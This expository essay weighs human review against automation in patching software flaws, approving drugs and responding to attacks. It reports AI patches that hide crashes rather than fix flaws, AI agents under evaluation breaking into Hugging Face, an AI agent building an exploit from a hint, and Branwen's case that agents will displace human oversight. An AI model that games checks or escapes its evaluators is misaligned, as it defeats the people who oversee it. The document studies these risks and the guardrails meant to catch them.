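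Another authorization shows the risk of the lower standard. On 28 March 2020 the FDA allowed hospitals to give Covid patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, on very little evidence. Patients had already taken the drug by the time the FDA revoked the permission 79 days later. A large British trial had just found no benefit, and the agency had concluded that the drug was unlikely to work and could cause dangerous heart rhythms.

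Rentosertib does not qualify for this route, because there is no declared emergency over pulmonary fibrosis. A patient with no other options can ask for an experimental drug outside a trial through a program called expanded access, if the company agrees to supply it.

### Harm that appears late

An operator who installs a bad software patch can often fix the machine within hours by going back to the old version, though some damage, such as stolen data, may remain. A drug company can stop selling a harmful pill within days, but people who have already taken it may have permanent injuries, some of which may take years to appear.

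Trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For the 18 or so patients in one group of rentosertib's Phase IIa trial, this upper limit is about one in six. For 3,000 patients, about as many as took part in zasocitinib's main trials, it is one in 1,000, and somewhat higher in practice because some of those patients received a placebo or another drug. If a million people then took the medicine, 1,000 of them could suffer a harm that never appeared in the trials and that no human or machine reviewer could have found in the trial data.

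Trials can also be too short to reveal a drug's harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes after about 18 months of use. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Rentosertib's Phase III patients will take the drug for 52 weeks, so the trial could end before a harm like this one appeared.

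Regulators deal with some of the uncertainty about a drug by approving it and requiring the company to keep studying it. This resembles letting a tool act and reviewing the result afterwards, and it works only if the later review happens. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of these studies behind schedule, which raises doubts about whether the agency can make manufacturers finish them. Approving drugs sooner on less evidence would create more of these studies, moving work from reviewers who usually meet their deadlines to a part of the system that is already late.

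## The AI Cyber Challenge: patches written and tested by machine

A computer can rebuild a patched program and rerun its tests in minutes, so machines might be able to do much more of the review. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the two-year AI Cyber Challenge to find out how much. In the contest, which ended in August 2025, AI systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source code without human help.

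### The contest and its results

Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, and seven reached the final. Zhang, Park and colleagues give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK* (2026), though some of them competed in it or helped to organize it. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), the systems ran for about 143 hours, and the teams could not intervene after installing them.

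The code came from 24 open-source projects, including curl. The organizers planted 63 flaws in it and wrote most of them by hand, so that language models could not recall a published fix. Some tasks covered a whole program, and others covered only a recent change.

A patch earned up to six points and a reproducer up to two, because a patch saves developers more work. A system that got half of its submissions on a task wrong lost only 6% of its points for that task, but a maintainer reviewing those submissions would have wasted about half of their time. Only 32% of the patches from the security company Theori were correct, mostly because it submitted bursts of bad ones on one or two tasks, but it still came third.

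DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The average patch took 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. In the final, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12.

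Reliability mattered as much as skill. Team Atlanta, a group from several universities and Samsung Research, won with nearly 80% more points than second-place Trail of Bits. The second- and third-place systems almost stopped scoring partway through the competition, probably because the compiled files of one large program filled their disks. A person could have cleared the disks, but the rules didn't allow anyone to intervene.

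DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a reproducer, a patch, a verdict on another tool's warning, or a bundle of these as a task, so the figure is not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 altogether on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. One system working alone would have cost less, because the seven often repaired the same flaws. The total leaves out the cost of building the systems and the work of judging the patches, which the organizers did by hand after the contest.

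### From a crash to a patch

All seven systems wrote patches in roughly the same way:

1. Reproduce the crash. The system runs the reproducer on a version of the program with built-in error detectors, which report the type of failure and the chain of functions that led to it.
2. Locate the cause. A language model reads the report and searches the code.
3. Draft a patch.
4. Rebuild the program with the patch.
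5. Run the reproducer again to see whether the program still fails.
6. Run the project's own tests to see whether anything else has broken. One of the seven systems skipped this step.
7. Submit the patch, unless it duplicates an earlier one.

If a patch failed a check, the system gave the error message to the model, which generated another patch. Before submitting a patch, most systems tested it against several reproducers (inputs that trigger the flaw), since attackers can often trigger the same flaw in more than one way. Three systems used a language model to check whether the patch fixed the cause, and two tested the patched program with unexpected input.

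*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written patch that stopped the reported crash but was still wrong. The original bug was in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a program passes values, called arguments, to a function, mruby stores up to 14 of them separately and packs them into a list if there are more. In one case the compiler, which translates the program before it runs, miscounted and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as a list and read memory it should not have.

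The crash report pointed to the part that runs the program, so the AI agent added a check there that the first argument is a list. The check stopped this crash, but other functions that read arguments the same way could still crash. If the first argument was a list, the program would continue with the wrong data and report no error. The developers had instead fixed the miscount in the compiler.

Rerunning a reproducer shows only that one input no longer causes one failure, and the project's tests show only that the behavior they cover still works. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass all these checks while the flaw remains reachable by another path. Team Atlanta therefore describes a passing patch as only "likely correct". Its example is a patch that wraps a whole Java program in code that catches every error, which stops the crash without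 fixing the flaw.

### When experts check patches that passed

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave the 63 planted flaws to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and to a simpler patching agent, both using language models from 2025. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed every automatic check and found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the simpler agent's were wrong.

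The contest's top two systems did better, with 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong. The fifth-placed team, Shellphish, submitted no wrong patches. It tested each patched program with unexpected input for five minutes before submitting, but Zhang and colleagues suspect it also happened to patch easier flaws.

Running Claude Code on the 63 flaws cost about $120 in model fees, and checking its patches took one person a week. At Contrast Security's rate of $72 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $2,880, about 24 times the model fees.

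Newer models have improved, but not enough to make the review unnecessary. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of agents and models from early 2026 on the same flaws and reviewed the results by hand. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. Even so, about 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, and the share reached about 40% for the weakest combination. Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by type of mistake, counting some of them more than once:

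| Mistake | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behavior | 55 | The patch added a necessary check but also skipped the work that should follow |
| Hid the symptom | 38 | It enlarged a memory buffer and left the miscalculated size |
| Added too weak a check | 28 | It still let an attacker request huge amounts of memory |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 | It trusted a length that the attacker supplies |
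| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 | It restricted a dangerous feature that it should have switched off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch was reasonable but imperfect |

A security specialist could easily miss the most common mistake, because recognizing it requires knowing what the program normally does. The four disputed patches also show that even experts don't always agree on what counts as a correct fix.

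Team Atlanta then had a model choose among patches from several agents, without telling it which were correct. When it had three candidates, the patches it chose were generally at least as good as those of the best single agent. A correct patch often stood out next to one that only suppressed the crash, but choosing doesn't help when all the candidates are wrong.

### Stricter automatic tests

Shen and colleagues tried to catch more of the wrong patches automatically. They first found that about a quarter of AI-written patches for published flaws closely resembled the developers' own, which suggests the models had seen some of the answers in training. So they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose cause was not where the program crashed, as in mruby, which makes their 213 tasks harder than average.

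Each patch then had to pass two further kinds of test. The program had to survive other inputs that triggered the same flaw, typically several dozen of them. It also had to pass the project's tests and produce the same output on harmless inputs as a version that the researchers had repaired and checked by hand. The table gives the share of tasks on which a patch passed:

| System | Stops the original crash | Also stops its variants | Also preserves normal behavior |
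|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 57% |
| Team Atlanta's contest system | 92% | 71% | 48% |
| Trail of Bits' contest system | 72% | 58% | 43% |
| Theori's contest system | 47% | 40% | 30% |

For the two leading agents, about 40% of the patches that stopped the original crash failed a later test. All three contest systems also used 2026 models, but their specialized software from 2025 gave them no advantage over general coding agents on these tasks. Increasing the budget up to fivefold barely raised the success rate.

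### Patches that maintainers would not accept

A correct patch can still be too long, ignore the project's conventions or be hard to maintain. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this problem in fixes for ordinary bugs. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the automatic tests.

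METR has already adjusted that figure for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged. Some rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke something else, and others were merely written badly. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore expects that better instructions and feedback could solve many of the problems. But each round of feedback takes a maintainer's time.

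### CodeMender and the released contest systems

CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, also writes and tests patches. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had contributed 72 of CodeMender's security fixes to open-source projects in six months. Its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, and the projects' maintainers decided whether to merge it. Google DeepMind did not say how many patches maintainers had turned down, so an acceptance rate cannot be calculated from the 72 fixes.

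In July 2026 Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to reports from its OSS-Fuzz testing service. OSS-Fuzz reports a flaw only after making the program fail, so false alarms are rare. The patches cover memory-safety flaws in C and C++ programs (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). Google withholds them from projects that restrict AI-written code, and any other project can opt out.

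Google engineers currently review each of these patches before a maintainer sees it, but Kilian and Ingram describe this review as temporary, for the test phase. Once the review ends, maintainers will be the first people to read the patches, as they already are for reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. The announcement does not include the number of patches maintainers have accepted, which would help Google decide whether it is safe to stop its own review.

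Google Cloud also offers CodeMender to business customers and promises to keep their developers "in the loop". Those developers would review changes to their own code, as developers do at Mozilla and Microsoft.

DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That count doesn't show how many of the teams' patches the projects accepted. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to use the systems. Theori had reached agreements with fewer than five operators, and one of its researchers said the biggest obstacle was getting permission.

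All seven teams published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still largely unusable for outsiders more than half a year later. They depended on a cloud set-up that no longer existed, and the winning one needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues, some of whom were on the winning team, adapted that team's flaw-finding software to run on one computer.

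It found ten new flaws in eight open-source projects. The researchers generated patches, tested them automatically and then reviewed them all by hand before sending them to the maintainers. When the researchers published, maintainers had fixed three of the flaws, confirmed a fourth and not yet responded to the other six. The three fixes were not necessarily the patches the researchers had suggested.

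### The judgment that remains

Computers can now do the parts of patch review that have a clear answer, such as checking whether the program builds, whether it still crashes and whether it passes its tests. They could also test patches against variants of the original crash, which a system can generate for newly found flaws too. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, such variants exposed wrong patches from the two leading agents on 16 to 22% of the tasks.

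The checks on normal behavior exposed wrong patches on another 19 to 23% of the tasks, but they relied on a correctly repaired version of the program, which doesn't yet exist for a newly found flaw. Someone who knows the program still has to decide how it should behave after the repair and whether the project should accept the new code. A machine-checked proof can cover every possible input, but a person has to check that it proves the right statement.

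Automatic testing can still shorten each review, but someone has to read every patch because nothing marks the wrong ones. If a fifth are wrong, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's test, a project that merged 100 patches without reading them would ship about 20 bad ones. For some of those, it would tell users it had fixed a flaw that attackers could still exploit.

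## Automatic response and updates: where machines already act without prior approval

Reviewing every patch causes a delay that attackers can use. In some parts of computer security, machines have long acted on rules written by people, without anyone approving each action first. For example, software can cut a suspicious computer off from the network within seconds, and browsers install their own updates.

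### How soon attacks begin

The main argument for letting machines act without prior approval is speed. Several security companies have published figures on how soon attackers use a flaw. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) draws on attacks against servers that run its free security software. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives Rapid7's count for the third quarter of 2026, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers the first half. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports on CrowdStrike's look at exploited flaws with published attack code.

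| Source | Exploited flaws counted | Clock starts at | First attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdSec | 332 in internet-facing servers, late 2024 to mid-2026 | Publication of the flaw | 36% within a day, 63% within a week |
| Rapid7, in Pogorelec | 43 of high or critical severity | Publication of the flaw | 71% within a week |
| VulnCheck | 495 of all ages | Publication of the flaw | 23% by the day of publication, median 80 days |
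| CrowdStrike, in Cerrudo | Those with public attack code | Publication of the code | 91% within 48 hours |

VulnCheck's median is much longer because it includes old flaws. Attackers first used about 30% of its 495 flaws more than a year after publication. All four counts leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) omits that qualification and applies the 91% to every flaw with public attack code, which would be a far more alarming finding.

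Whether attacks are speeding up is less clear. VulnCheck's median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, similar to 2024 and 2025. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked involved AI in an operational role, and people still chose the targets.

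People are already slow by comparison. Organizations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Since June, US federal agencies have had 72 hours to fix the most dangerous of these flaws on publicly exposed systems. More than a third of the flaws in CrowdSec's data came under attack in the first 24 hours.

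Some attacks begin before a patch exists, so faster patching cannot stop them. Defenders then have to notice the intruder and limit the damage, and they have even less time to do that. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between a criminal's first access to a network and the move to a second machine. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells software that stops intruders, so it benefits from alarming figures, but even two hours would be short for a team that has to wake someone up.

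### When a hint is enough

Attackers can also learn of a flaw from the work of fixing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 a researcher privately reported that an attacker could use cohttp to read files outside a website's public folder. A web address can contain "..", which means "go up one folder". cohttp removed these steps before it decoded the address, so an attacker could hide them by encoding the slashes.

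In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes giving an AI agent only the affected code and the general kind of problem. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related flaws, and his agent built a working attack in under a minute. He then published the proposed fix so that more people could review it. About ten minutes later, his own website began receiving requests that tried the same technique.

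The timing may partly be coincidence, because automated scanners have tried encoded slashes on web servers for decades. Other evidence is stronger. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026) reports that when the web server nginx published a fix in March, an AI tool that watches public code changes produced a test that crashed nginx the same day, before any advisory had named the affected part. jefftk's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* describes a Linux flaw whose fix was public but whose importance was secret until an outsider recognized what the change was for.

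Madhavapeddy argues that secrecy no longer gives defenders much time, because an agent needs only a rough idea of where to look. He cites a 2024 experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws (87%) when it had their published descriptions, but only one (7%) without them. The Linux kernel project already treats flaws found with AI as public, and a message on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) proposes the same approach.

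The experiment also supports keeping the hint private. If a description makes so much difference, an attacker who doesn't know where to look is much worse off, though this advantage shrinks as models improve. OCaml's (2026) timeline for the cohttp case shows three days of private work, then six days between the public fix and the release. The project used those six days to get more reviewers. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* (2026) credits four people with reviewing the fix, including Madhavapeddy, who had helped to write it. curl's rule of merging severe fixes no more than 48 hours before a release would have cut the exposure by two thirds, but only people with access to the private copy could have reviewed the code.

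### Alerts that nobody examines

A security operations center is a team that watches an organization's computers for signs of attack. Its software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country. An analyst then has to find out whether the employee is traveling, what else the account has done and whether other machines show the same signs. Cyberrey's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* (2026) gives an example of why this takes time. A failed login looks harmless alone but looks like an attack if the account then gains new privileges and copies a large file, and different tools may have recorded the three events.

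Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for investigating alerts, reported in 2025 that the organizations in its survey received an average of 960 alerts a day. A full investigation took 70 minutes, and 40% of alerts were never investigated. Fully investigating the other 60% would take 672 hours a day, or 84 people working eight-hour shifts. Few organizations have a team that size, so most of those investigations are probably brief. Seventy minutes is also more than twice the average breakout time, so an analyst who investigates an alert fully may finish after the intruder has reached a second machine.

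Analysts have reasons to skip alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives* and found that many supposed false alarms were correct detections of harmless behavior, such as an administrator running an unusual program. Better detection doesn't remove these alerts, because the behavior was detected correctly and someone still has to know that the administrator was allowed to run the program.

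AI tools can gather this context, and many teams now use them. Even so, Davison's (2026) report on Prophet's latest survey is headlined *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*. About two thirds of threats still need a person to resolve them, and teams spend most of their time sorting alerts and collecting data, according to *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026).

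### Software that isolates a computer

Automatic containment lets software restrict a suspected intruder before an analyst has looked at the alert. The oldest version is the account lockout. After a set number of wrong passwords, the system refuses further attempts for a while. Microsoft's Defender, a security product for companies, has a much broader version called automatic attack disruption, which works roughly like this:

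1. **Trigger.** The software combines signals from computers, accounts and email, and acts only when together they strongly suggest an attack in progress. One odd login is not enough.
2. **Permitted actions.** It can disable an account or make other protected computers refuse connections from a suspect one. It doesn't repair anything or pursue the intruder.
3. **Exemptions.** Administrators can exclude accounts and groups of computers that the business can't do without.
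4. **Reversal.** The security team sees each action in a list and can undo it there, by enabling the account or reconnecting the computer.

Exemptions from automatic response are a weak point. A company hesitates to let software disconnect the server that checks everyone's passwords, because a false alarm would stop all work. An intruder wants control of that server because everyone depends on it. One compromise is to let the software block only certain kinds of connection to the server.

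There are few independent figures on how often such products isolate the wrong computer. In 2024, MITRE began including harmless activity in its tests of security products, so that a product could no longer look perfect by flagging everything. But a test lab doesn't reproduce the unexpected things that thousands of employees do, so the tests may not show how often these mistakes happen in a real organization.

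Invented numbers can illustrate the error rate that automatic isolation would need. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of being falsely isolated on any day. That gives about 37 false isolations a year. If five real intrusions also lead to one isolation each, only about 12% of isolations are correct. But if each mistake interrupts one employee's work for an hour, the company loses less than one person's work week over the year.

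Acting at once makes sense when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of a mistake, or when

probability that the alarm is real > C ÷ (C + H)

where C is the cost of a wrong action and H is the harm an intruder would do before a person could respond. For a laptop with C of $100 and H of $100,000, a probability of 0.1% is enough. For a payment server whose outage costs $200,000, the same H requires 67%. A faster security team lowers H and so weakens the case for automatic action. An easy way to reverse mistakes lowers C and strengthens it.

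The formula treats mistakes as independent, but they may not be. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified an essential Windows XP file as a virus. Computers around the world lost their network connections or kept restarting because they had all received the same faulty rule. Attackers can also trigger a response deliberately. Anyone who knows a company's usernames can enter wrong passwords until the lockout shuts out its employees.

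Setting simple blocks to expire can spare people from reversing some of them by hand. CrowdSec tracked the internet addresses from which attackers searched for React2Shell, a flaw published in December 2025. Attackers were still using only 5.3% of the earliest addresses after a week, and 0.2% after twelve weeks. They rent the addresses from cloud companies and soon give them up, so a permanent block does little for security and may later shut out a legitimate customer who rents the same address.

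By 2026, AI agents had taken over part of the investigation that comes before a response. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in podcast notes from GRC. They had begun to contain the damage and reconstruct events before OpenAI's staff contacted them. Because the statement credits people and agents together, it does not show that the agents acted without approval. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) finds that trust in these tools still lags behind their use.

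### Updates that install themselves

An automatic update removes a different human check, the machine owner's review before installation. Engineers at the software's maker have still approved the change. Google's Chrome browser has updated this way from the start, and most phones and home computers do too.

WordPress, a program for running websites, has installed its own minor and security releases by default since 2013. Its plugins, add-ons written by many different people, normally update themselves only if the site's owner turns this on. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, a third of newly exploited flaws were in programs for managing websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Attackers still find unpatched code in plugins, but plugins also get much less review than WordPress itself, so the difference between the two doesn't measure the effect of automatic updates.

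Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to release fixes faster, but points out that they cannot copy Google, which controls the copy of Chrome on each user's computer. A fix to a library such as cohttp protects nobody until the developers who use it update their own programs. The August release leaves one new protection switched off because existing programs may depend on the old behavior, so each developer has to decide whether to turn it on.

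### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon, a program that detects intruders, responds to them automatically and receives automatic updates. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike sent customers two kinds of update. It tested new versions of the program extensively and let customers stay a version or two behind. It sent "rapid response content", small files specifying which behavior Falcon should look for, to everyone at once.

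At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file with two new detection rules for its Falcon software. According to the company's analysis, published that August, the definition for this type of rule listed 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so Falcon had never looked it up. One of the new rules required a specific value. When Falcon tried to look up the missing item, it read memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed.

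The check that failed was a program called the Content Validator, which examined each new file automatically. It was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, so it passed the file. CrowdStrike trusted the validator and the success of earlier rules, and did not first run the new ones on an ordinary Windows computer. A person reading the file would probably have missed the problem, since nothing in the rule itself was wrong. Loading the file on one test machine would have revealed the problem within minutes and taken almost none of the expert time that limits curl or the FDA.

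CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. They included machines at hospitals, banks and airlines. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights.

Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that had not yet loaded it. The others crashed again each time they started, usually before they could download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, find and type in a long recovery key. CrowdStrike estimated that about 99% of its Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would have taken 2.1 million hours, or about a thousand years of full-time work. The actual figure may be lower because some computers recovered after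 repeated restarts, but the update still created far more human work than testing it would have taken.

A staged release sends an update to a small share of machines first and waits for signs of trouble. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would have known within minutes. The rest would have gone without two new detection rules for that hour. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files, let customers delay them, and added a check on the number of values.

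Staged rollout depends on having many users and a fault that is easy to see. If a fault crashes one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 85,000 machines should produce eight or nine crashes, while a first stage of 100 machines would have about a 1% chance of producing any. Some faults produce no signal at any stage, such as a detection rule that misses an attack or a patch that stops one crash but leaves the flaw reachable.

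Releasing a fix in stages also conflicts with Madhavapeddy's argument. An attacker among the first 1% of users to receive the fix can use it to work out an attack on the other 99%. A delay of an hour is a small risk for most flaws, but a week would be a large one.

### Where owners accept it

People have mostly let machines act without approval where the action is narrow. A lockout can only refuse a login, and Defender can disable an account but not rewrite the company's software. The risk depends on how much harm an action can do, which may be more than it appears. CrowdStrike's file contained only detection rules, but Falcon read them inside the kernel, so a mistake in handling one could stop the computer. Customers could reasonably have thought the file was safer than a new version of the program.

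Automatic changes can also be hard to reverse. The faulty update could be fixed by deleting one file, but the repair took days because the update had disabled the machines that would have received the correction. Even an easy repair is too slow if someone has to visit each of millions of machines. A safer design keeps the means of reversal outside the part that can fail. For instance, Chrome can crash without preventing Windows from starting, and an analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop from another computer.

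Someone also has to answer for the results of automatic actions. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, apologized to a committee of the US Congress in September 2024, and Delta sued the company the following month. Customers had accepted rapid updates from a company they could identify and sue. They can't hold a volunteer who maintains a software library accountable in the same way. Inside an organization, the person responsible is usually whoever sets the trigger and the exemptions, and they need to see which actions were wrong so they can adjust those settings.

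Most of this automation doesn't need an AI agent that can plan. A lockout counts wrong passwords, an updater checks that a file comes from its maker before installing it, and Falcon compared events with a list of rules. CrowdSec sends "virtual patches" to hundreds of thousands of servers. These are rules that block the traffic an attack would use, without changing the vulnerable program. People can test such a rule before releasing it because it always handles the same input the same way. The CrowdStrike failure shows that this testing is still necessary.

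## Does relieving the limit require autonomy?

Account lockouts and browser updates already act without anyone's approval, but they can do only a few simple things. Some people want AI agents to go much further and repair the flaws they find without waiting for a person. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI multiplies findings faster than organizations can add reviewers.
2. Findings that nobody handles leave people exposed, because attackers can find the same flaws.
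3. Only machines can clear the excess.
4. Defenders must therefore give machines authority to act.

### How well each step holds

The claim that AI finds flaws faster than people can review them fits curl, whose seven maintainers got ten reports a day for most of a week, and the NVD, where a new team took six months to train. It fits Mozilla and Microsoft less well, since both reassigned enough paid staff to fix several times as many flaws as the year before. Growth in findings may also slow, because a program contains a limited number of flaws, and most of what Anthropic's scanner found in curl in November was trivial. If AI tools are mainly finding old flaws, defenders need extra reviewers for only a year or two, and giving machines permanent authority would be hard to justify. But newer tools sometimes find flaws that earlier ones missed, and programmers now use AI to write code that contains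 new flaws. Nobody has good data on which effect is larger.

Attackers can find the same flaws, since researchers with similar tools often report the same bug on the same day. But attackers use only about 1.4% of published flaws, and 36 of the scanner's 45 findings in curl were ordinary bugs. Most of Anthropic's 31,590 unread candidates would probably never hurt anyone, but nobody knows which ones would until somebody reads them. In medicine there is no attacker, and the disease harms patients while they wait. But people with pulmonary fibrosis are mostly waiting for rentosertib's trial results, and giving a machine authority to approve the drug would not make those results arrive sooner.

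People have also shortened review queues without automating the work. curl raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, and the Linux kernel project made reporters test their own fixes. Neither change would clear a backlog like Anthropic's, which grew even with six security firms working on it. At that volume, machines have to do some of the checking.

A machine can check findings without permission to change anything, so relieving the limit doesn't necessarily require autonomy. Mozilla's harness discards suspected bugs that it can't reproduce, and people still review the patches. A machine needs authority to act only where waiting for approval causes the delay. Installing updates is the clearest example, because engineers at the software's maker have already approved the patch. Automatic installation could remove much of the usual delay of almost three months without letting a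 machine write or approve any code.

### Why Branwen expects tools to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that people will hand over authority to AI whether or not they have to. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal to build only "Tool AIs", which give answers and leave people to act on them, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Branwen expects "Agent AIs", which act by themselves, to outcompete Tool AIs because they will be faster and smarter.

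The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest step limits a whole process. Suppose a person needs an hour to approve each result:

| AI's working time | Person's share of the total | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 50% | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 91% | 11 times |

The person does the same work in every row but becomes a bigger obstacle as the AI improves. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. A firm that put people into that loop would lose to its rivals, so people may struggle to step in when something goes wrong. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because of faulty software.

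People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that programs suggested, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including misclicks.

Neither example transfers directly to software repair. A chess program wins or loses each game, so its performance without a partner is easy to measure, but a wrong patch may pass every test and go undetected for years. By the measure in the table, Contrast Security's scan would have been 255 times faster without reviewers, but the company would not have known which findings were true.

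Branwen also argues that an agent can choose what to look at, how long to work on it and which experiment to try next. An agent can match any tool by only answering questions, so it should never perform worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Mozilla's experience supports this, since its AI reviews became practical only once the models could run tests. But those models acted in a test environment, so Mozilla's experience is a good reason to let agents work independently there and a much weaker reason to let them change software that people are using.

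Branwen admits that laws, the fear of rare disasters and failures that hit many systems at once may slow or stop the change, but expects the pressure towards agents to continue. He mainly predicts what competition will make people do, rather than judging what would be best for them. In security, attackers add to the pressure because they can try things without anyone's approval.

### Bengio's safeguard without goals

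*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes, estimate probabilities and judge actions without having goals of its own. The paper is mainly about the risk of people losing control of powerful agents, and much less about overworked reviewers. The July 2026 break-in by AI agents under evaluation shows that capable cyber agents can become a security risk.

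One use of a Scientist AI would be as a guardrail, a system that checks an agent's proposed action before it takes effect:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, since rules in ordinary language are ambiguous.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them.
3. It blocks the action if the probability is above a threshold, and it can pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to a person.

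The guardrail should be stricter when its estimate is uncertain. For instance, if it estimates a 1% chance that a patch does harm, with an upper bound of 5%, it should reject the patch when the limit is 2%.

Under this proposal, most actions would proceed without human approval. People would set the limit and handle the cases that the guardrail refers to them. Bengio and Branwen therefore disagree less about human review than about whether a system without goals can be good enough to rely on. Bengio and colleagues also concede that defending humanity against a rogue AI may one day require a safe agent with superhuman abilities.

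For software repair, the hard part is getting a trustworthy probability. Of the patches that the guardrail gives a 2% chance of being wrong, about 2% should be wrong. In Team Atlanta's 2026 test, a fifth of the best agent's patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check, and a guardrail would have to detect most of those. Bengio and colleagues present the full Scientist AI as a long-term plan and suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails in the meantime, though they describe these guardrails as not perfectly reliable.

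### Security practitioners in 2026

Anthropic already uses a similar AI check in Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. Claude Code used to ask the developer to approve each command that its settings did not allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August an automatic check would decide instead for most individual and small-team customers. The check blocks commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the developer's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer.

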